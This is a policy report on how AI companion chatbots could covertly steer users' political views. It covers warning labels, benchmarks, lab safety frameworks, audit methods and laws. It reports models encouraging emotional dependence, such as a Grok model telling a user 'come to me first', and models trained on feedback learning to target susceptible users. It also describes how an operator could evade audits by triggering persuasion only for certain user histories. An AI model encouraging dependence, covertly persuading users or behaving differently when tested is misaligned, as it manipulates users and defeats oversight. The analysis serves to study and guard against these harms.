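Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is easy, but it seems to do very little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

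ChatGPT prompts teenagers to take a break during long sessions, and in 2024 Character.AI introduced a notice that appears after an hour of use. These prompts may help someone who has lost track of time, but users can dismiss them in a second. They would also do little against mass influence, because participants in the four-week trial became attached with five to ten minutes of use a day.

A clean exit means the companion accepts a goodbye without pleading or hinting that it has more to say. The wellbeing app Flourish already does this. Outsiders can easily test for clean exits, so an operator that abandoned them would risk getting caught.

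### Limits on memory and the use of emotional data

An operator can let a companion's notes on its users expire after a few weeks, or let users read and delete them. Shorter memories would give the operator less information for choosing whom to persuade. New users probably wouldn't miss the notes much, since memory did little to strengthen bonds in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues. People who have confided in a companion for years might object more strongly.

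An operator can also store notes about moods and relationships where its advertising and political systems cannot access them. Keeping this information separate is harder in a chatbot than on a website, because the same model may comfort Maya and write the recommendation, and its input includes the current conversation, which shows her distress. A stricter design would send only "a thriller under $10" to a separate system that writes the recommendation.

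Neither protection would survive a dishonest operator, or a new owner that had made no promises about the chats it acquired.

### How benchmarks test companion behaviour

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark that gives several models the same messages and scores whether their replies reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries. The researchers identified behaviours such as naming the AI or preferring it to people in 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship, then had three language models write messages that displayed each behaviour. In one of the 368 messages, a user tells the AI that it is the only one who truly understands them. A reply that claims human feelings, for example, reinforces companionship, while one that points the user towards other people maintains boundaries. All the models tested gave reinforcing replies much more often.

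INTIMA's tests consist of a single message, so they cannot show what happens when a user gradually asks for more. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 play four invented users in longer conversations, with five versions of each user. One user, Ray, is a widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In the control version, he never seeks a bond. In three others he does one of three things, which are treating the AI as a person, expressing affection for it or handing it his decisions, and in the fifth he does all three. In these four versions, he goes a little further with each message, up to 12, and keeps pushing when the AI objects. Running all five versions of the four users on eight models, five times each, produced 800 conversations.

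Two language models then judged each reply on seven signals, including whether the AI returned affection and whether it encouraged dependence. Scores ran from 0 for maintaining boundaries to 3 for actively encouraging the bond. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, at 0.14, and an older version of Grok had the highest, at 0.99. Another Grok model said "come to me first" to a user who was handing over decisions. Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than a model's size.

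Those averages come from the first judge, the same Claude model that played the users. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, so bias towards Claude probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the two judges used the scale very differently.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score when the user sought no bond | 0.29 | 1.21 |
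| Highest model's average divided by the lowest's | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Models that clearly got worse under combined pressure | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Clear increases under one kind of pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

If a regulator set the maximum acceptable average score at 1, all eight models would pass with the first judge, but at least some would fail with the second. Singh and colleagues therefore trust the ranking more than the scores and call for human raters to check both judges.

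CoMPASS also measures only how a model responds to a user who wants a bond, not whether it would try to start one. It tested general models, whereas a companion app adds a character and its own instructions. *CompanionSafe* (2026) comes closer to such apps by having the tested model play a companion character, without being told what the test is about, while another model plays a user who applies pressure. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measures good companionship as well, including whether the AI challenges the user when appropriate. This matters because a benchmark that only penalised warmth would give its highest score to a cold companion that users wouldn't want.

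Any operator can run these tests before a release and fix the problems they find. The tests would not reveal a secret instruction about the rent law, because they check for excessive intimacy and unsafe replies, and a politically slanted companion could avoid both.

### What leading laboratories' policies cover

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and they treat persuasion in different ways. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but dropped the category in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz called that argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

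OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with election interference as an example. It defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring did help OpenAI find the propagandists who used ChatGPT, but it doesn't protect users if the company doing the monitoring wants to influence them.

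Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further by including a critical capability level, a threshold that triggers extra safeguards, for harmful manipulation. When Google introduced the category, it described models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google has also run experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both whether a model changes participants' beliefs and behavior and how often it uses manipulative tactics. The second measure could identify a manipulative model even when its attempts fail.

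The capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But it also writes in the scaling policy that once AI can automate research in key fields, developers will probably need controls that stop even their chief executives from getting around internal rules on how staff use the models. This recommendation is about catastrophic harm, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally. A similar control on a companion's instructions would make it harder for one executive acting in bad faith to add a political message.

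These frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them. A small companion service can download an open model and run it without any such framework, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed experimentally that even a model small enough for a laptop can be highly persuasive.

### Catching covert steering with repeated prompts

Outsiders can look for a hidden slant by asking a companion the same questions over time. Suppose a tenants' charity wants to know whether Maya's companion has started to argue against the rent law. The charity writes questions about the law, such as whether it would force small landlords to sell. It words some questions as if the law is good and others as if it is bad. It also includes questions about subjects the operator has no reason to slant.

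Every week, the charity sends the questions from new accounts through the ordinary app, since the operator might apply different instructions elsewhere. Graders who don't know when each answer was written then mark whether it leans for or against the law. The charity needs many answers because chatbots vary their wording and arguments. Suppose that 10% of answers lean against the law at first and the charity wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. By the standard formula, it needs

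(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

answers from before the change and as many from after it. Repeated answers to one question tend to resemble one another, so it should write more questions rather than ask the same few again and again.

A shift could happen without anyone intending it, because the operator updated the model or because landlords were in the news. News would be the more likely cause if rival chatbots shifted too, and a general update would be more likely if the companion also changed its answers on unrelated subjects. If only one company's product changed suddenly, and only on the rent law, that would justify asking the company for the instructions it gave the companion.

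### What new accounts cannot reveal

An operator could defeat this audit by telling the companion to raise the law only with users who have complained about a landlord and seem undecided. The charity's new accounts have no such history, so they would receive balanced answers no matter how many the charity opened. This targeting could also arise without an instruction. Williams and colleagues found, using simulated users, that training on feedback alone can teach a model to single out the few users who are susceptible.

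Access to real accounts would help auditors. If a companion slants its answers for 2% of users, the chance that a random sample of *k* accounts includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. An auditor needs 149 accounts for a 95% chance, and must still recognise the slant. Covert persuasion may also begin only when a conversation offers an opening, as it did in the eight-week experiment, so checking one conversation per account may not be enough.

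Auditors could instead build up conversation histories with simulated users, who might complain about their landlords for a month before the test begins. Lindahl describes a team at Carnegie Mellon that hopes developers will use simulated conversations to find risks before release. If a campaign is covert, though, the auditor has to guess which histories trigger it, and the operator may recognise the fake users. Volkswagen did something similar with cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests.

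To close the gap, an auditor needs to run the live system on real histories. With Maya's permission, the auditor could send her latest message through the system several times with her stored notes, then several times with the landlord in those notes replaced by a troublesome car. If the companion argued against the rent law only in the first case, the auditor would know that her history had triggered the argument. The auditor could then repeat the test without the operator's instructions to see whether they were responsible. The auditor could do this on the operator's computers and take away only the scores, so that nobody copied Maya's conversations.

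The auditor would also need dated records of every change to the instructions, the model, the memory system and the rules for unprompted messages, and evidence that these records describe the system people use. Apple already provides such evidence for some AI requests from its phones. The phones send data only after verifying that the server is running software Apple has published. A companion company could do the same with its instructions. This would guarantee that the auditor had tested the right model, but it would not expose a slant the company had trained into it.

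Users can supply some of this evidence without the operator's help by donating their chat histories, as some Character.AI users did for Zhang and colleagues. An auditor could then compare how companions discuss the same subject with different donors. But donated chats would not include the hidden instructions, and a dishonest operator would have a strong reason to refuse fuller access.

### Warnings and AI literacy

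Users might learn to be wary of a companion even if nobody can inspect it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a lesson, a few sentences long, on how AI models can sound confident without being balanced and how people can prompt them to persuade or to present information selectively. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, participants then discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views.

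The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not detectably lower trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this offered no clear extra protection. The 48% figure depends on how the researchers combined their results, because the conversations moved opinions much more on some topics than on others. The average reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning.

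Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a more specific warning. Besides the AI label, one group saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Knowing the chatbot's goal evidently protected people far better than knowing only that it was an AI.

Warnings may work less well for the topics people usually discuss with companions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. But they remained about as convinced that they were right and about as willing to make amends, and they felt just as understood. The results are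 consistent with only a small benefit, of at most about 0.2 standard deviations. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that argues with them than one that agrees.

*Just the Facts* (2026) also found no clear protection from warning participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. The AI's effect was about 11 points without the warning, and the results are compatible with the warning doing anything from reducing that effect by 6 points to slightly increasing it. The experiment can't rule out that the warning halved the effect, as in the political experiments. If the warning does little here, that would be welcome, since the AI was using evidence to correct a false belief.

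But warnings can weaken true arguments too. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a chatbot correct economic misconceptions and told it to be truthful. Among participants who had read that the chatbot was biased against their party, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more. A politician who dislikes chatbots' answers could therefore make them less persuasive by calling the chatbots partisan, even if the charge is false.

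A dishonest operator won't warn its own users, and it could lie about its instructions if required to disclose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. Schools or phone makers could give Orchinik and Rand's general warning without the operator's help. But participants in these experiments read the warning just before a single conversation, whereas Maya might read it once and then talk to her companion every evening for a year.

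## Laws on companion chatbots and manipulative AI

A dishonest operator will reveal the instructions it gives its chatbot only if a law compels it to. Suppose the operator of Maya's companion secretly tells it to argue against the rent law whenever a user mentions housing. Maya is an adult, and the companion makes only true claims, never pretends to be human and responds properly to any talk of suicide. The table shows how the main laws would treat that instruction as of 5 December 2026.

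| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Effect on the secret instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | None |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly from July 2027 | Minors | None for adults whose age the operator has checked |
| New York Article 47 | Since November 2025 | All users | None |
| New York Article 48 | From January 2027 | Minors | Bars the companion from giving minors its opinion |
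| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Since February 2025 | Everyone | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
| EU political advertising regulation | Since October 2025 | Everyone | Probably requires a label naming the sponsor |
| China's interim measures | Since July 2026 | The public in China | Gives regulators grounds to stop it |
| UK general law | Various dates | Everyone | Clearest if a foreign state is behind it |

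### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that gives human-like replies and can meet "a user's social needs". Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a protocol that keeps it from producing suicidal content and refers users in crisis to a helpline. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not mention manipulation or persuasion, and Maya's operator would comply with every clause.

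New York's Article 47, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has similar rules on self-harm and disclosure. The state attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law's definition of emotion recognition includes reading emotions from text, which is how companions mostly learn about users' moods. But the law uses that definition only to decide which products it covers, and doesn't limit how operators use the emotions they infer.

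Article 48 goes much further for minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 28 October. The text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve unsafe features, several of which would restrict persuasion. A chatbot may not present minors with "personal opinions or emotional appeals", flatter them, or use personal information they shared more than twelve hours earlier. If Maya were 16, a companion that said "I think this law would hurt you" would break the first rule, and one that brought up last week's quarrel with her landlord would break the last. It could still give her a slanted summary of the news if it didn't present the summary as its own opinion. The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

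California's SB 1119 is also for minors. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming emotions, encouraging minors to rely on them for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. Memory and notifications will be off by default. Operators may use a child's chats only for purposes such as providing the service and keeping users safe, which should rule out using them to pick targets for a political campaign. Penalties reach $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations.

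Both laws could protect some adults by accident. A California operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections. New York forbids the listed features unless the operator has established that the user is an adult. A companion service in New York therefore could not lawfully let its companion give Maya political opinions until it had checked her age. The strictest American rules against political steering will thus mainly cover people too young to vote.

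SB 1119 also requires independent audits, the first by 2029, but they cover child safety, not political slant. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI, and these apps are cheaper to buy than a large AI company.

### Other American laws

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Where the laws address emotional manipulation, they mostly protect minors and describe it through examples, such as discouraging a child from seeking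 help from adults.

A few bills would reach further. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a Virginia bill to curb emotional dependence among users of all ages, which legislators have held over until 2027, and a Tennessee bill against training manipulative chatbots, which passed both chambers in 2026. The August list of enacted laws in Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) does not include the Tennessee bill. In Congress, according to the same tracker, the House had passed the KIDS Act and Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, but none of the three was yet law.

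General consumer law may be more useful against Maya's operator than any companion statute. Federal and state laws forbid companies from deceiving customers. If the operator had promised, as OpenAI has, not to hide relevant facts to nudge users, the secret instruction would make that promise false. The attorney general would not have to show that Maya had become dependent or changed her mind. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. That case concerns safety and is still at an early stage. An operator that had promised nothing would be harder to sue, although concealing a fact that matters to customers can also count as deception.

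Federal election law would offer little help, because it regulates spending on candidates, not on policies such as a rent law. So far, there seem to have been no public penalties under California's or New York's companion chatbot laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws with a general ban on manipulative AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5 covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour. A regulator would have to show that the technique

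- appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision,
- led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
- caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines on the ban, as summarised by Freshfields, define manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence, alter or control behaviour, and deceptive ones as those that present false or misleading information. Maya's companion gives only true arguments, but hiding the operator's purpose could make the technique manipulative. Harm would be much harder to prove, because the act's recitals mention damage to health and financial interests, and a changed opinion about rent control is neither. A tenant whose rent later rose could claim a financial loss, but would struggle to trace it to the chatbot.

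The act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A companion that targeted Maya because she was in debt might fall under this ban. The ban does not list loneliness or attachment to the companion, though a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a social situation.

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they don't apply to a companion that infers a user's mood from typed messages. The act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere requires notice to the people exposed to it.

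EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August. Providers must now tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Stricter duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, will apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 as part of the simplification measures described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

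The EU's regulation on political advertising is less famous but fits the test case better. It covers messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative process, including those an organisation produces in-house. Such messages must carry a label that names the sponsor, and the sponsor may not target people using sensitive data such as their political opinions. The regulation seems to cover an operator that campaigns through its own companion, though regulators may dispute whether a chatbot's reply is an advertisement. A label that revealed the message's purpose might help, since people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were harder to persuade once they had seen the chatbot's instructions.

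Companies that break the AI Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized" because each country has its own authorities. No fine for manipulation under the act appears to be public. In the best-known penalty against a companion company, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law in 2025 to fine Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and lacking adequate age checks.

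### China and the United Kingdom

China has the most detailed national rules on AI companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued them and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to companies that offer the public AI services with human-like personalities and emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that a provider must send the provincial internet regulator a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

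The December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. It also forbade "emotional traps" and misleading information that lead users to make unreasonable decisions. These rules would give a regulator grounds to act against Maya's operator without proving much harm. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) notes that the draft also barred content that endangers national security. An operator that secretly opposed a government policy could get into trouble under that clause, but one that secretly supported the policy probably would not.

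The UK relies mainly on general laws. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, including those that users create and share on a platform, and in February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Those rules would not cover lawful arguments about rent. But if a foreign government were secretly behind the instruction, the operator might be committing foreign interference under the National Security Act 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, but consumer law mainly protects people's decisions about buying and using products. It would apply more easily if the operator had advertised the companion as impartial.

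UK and EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about political opinions, health and sex lives. An operator that used Maya's private chats to work out which tenants were undecided would probably need the tenants' explicit consent. If the operator sent the same argument to every user who mentioned housing, this rule would restrict it much less.

### Selling a companion service with its chats

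When a companion chatbot company goes bankrupt, US law limits its sale of personal information if its privacy policy forbids such transfers. The company must either follow the policy or get the court's approval. Before approving the sale, the court must give a privacy ombudsman a chance to advise on it and find no sign that it would break other laws.

Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered one, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the review will also cover AI-related assets. The ombudsman cannot veto the sale.

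Character.AI's policy allowed transfers of personal information if the business was sold. This is hard to reconcile with another line of the policy, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats*: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. The assets included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users, which could help a new owner find vulnerable people.

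States had asked for nine conditions on the data, but Character.ai's draft contract for bidders included none, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Such conditions have precedents. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission sued the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart for offering its customer list for sale after promising never to share it. The settlement would have allowed a sale only to a buyer that took over the whole business and kept the promise, but a Disney subsidiary instead paid to have the list destroyed. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to keep honouring the company's privacy policies and customers' deletion requests.

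Other laws only partly restrict the transfer of users' chats to a company's new owner. California's main privacy law doesn't treat the transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over the business and uses the data consistently with the law. A buyer that wants to use the data in a materially different way must notify users first. SB 1119 forbids operators to sell children's chat data, but only from July 2027, and it does not say whether a takeover counts as selling. A federal rule restricts bulk transfers of sensitive data to buyers linked to China, Russia and a few other countries, so it would not affect an ordinary American investor. A buyer would need its own legal basis to process sensitive chats from users in Europe.

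These rules protect the data but do little to limit the new owner's power to influence users. A buyer could delete every old chat, follow the privacy policy and still add the instruction about the rent law the next day. The California and New York companion laws do not require a new owner to tell users that it has taken over or changed the companion's political instructions.

### Free speech

In the United States, a law that simply banned companions from favouring a policy would probably fail in court, because the First Amendment protects one-sided political argument, including by companies. A user may also want a socialist or a conservative companion, and it is hard to see why the state should prevent that.

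A requirement to disclose political instructions would have a better chance in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld rules requiring them to reveal it. Maya could then keep her companion, knowing whose political instructions it was following. The rule would have to be narrow, since almost any instruction about fairness or health could seem political to somebody. It might cover only instructions to favour a side in an election, a referendum or a pending bill.

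Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, in an early ruling in a case brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide. New York's ban on giving minors "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable, because the Supreme Court in 2011 struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The federal government may also challenge state laws. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a Justice Department task force created under an executive order to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and other grounds.

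### Vague definitions

Legislators also have trouble defining which chatbots companion laws cover. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that advocates worry a vague definition in California's law would invite disputes. The phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" could describe almost any fluent chatbot. New York's Article 47 is more precise, but it covers a product only if it has three features, including asking unprompted questions about emotions. An operator could avoid the law by removing those questions and keeping everything else.

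Article 48 closes that loophole by covering nearly any AI that holds a conversation, but this makes it too broad. A general chatbot that told a 15-year-old her essay was excellent might break the rule against flattery. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), because he worried that its broad restrictions could amount to banning these products for minors.

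When laws list specific behaviours, as both states' laws now do, companies at least know what to avoid. Listing works well for a chatbot's claims of loneliness or pleas not to leave, which anyone can recognise in a transcript. Selective political arguments are harder to list because each one may be true and harmless by itself. The EU's general ban can cover tactics nobody thought to list, but its requirement of significant harm excludes most of the small shifts that would add up to mass influence.

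### State control over companions

The most fundamental objection to regulation is that it could give governments the power it is meant to keep from companies. China's regulators receive safety assessments of every large companion service and help decide which content endangers national security. The government could already pressure operators, so the rules may not have created the danger, but they give officials more detailed knowledge of the services they could use to promote government policies.

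Democracies face a milder version of the problem. New York's attorney general can add to the list of banned features by regulation, but only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and courts can review the decision. The EU's AI Act has a larger gap. DLA Piper (2025) points out that its exceptions for areas such as national security apply even to the banned practices. A security service that used a companion solely for national security could therefore fall outside the ban on manipulation.

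Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring operators to keep dated records of the political instructions they give companions, including any that a government requested, and to let independent auditors inspect them. Such a law would give officials no say over which views a companion may express. Dividing enforcement among several authorities would help too. The EU's fragmented system may be slow to catch a manipulative company, but it also makes it harder for one government to control every companion in Europe.
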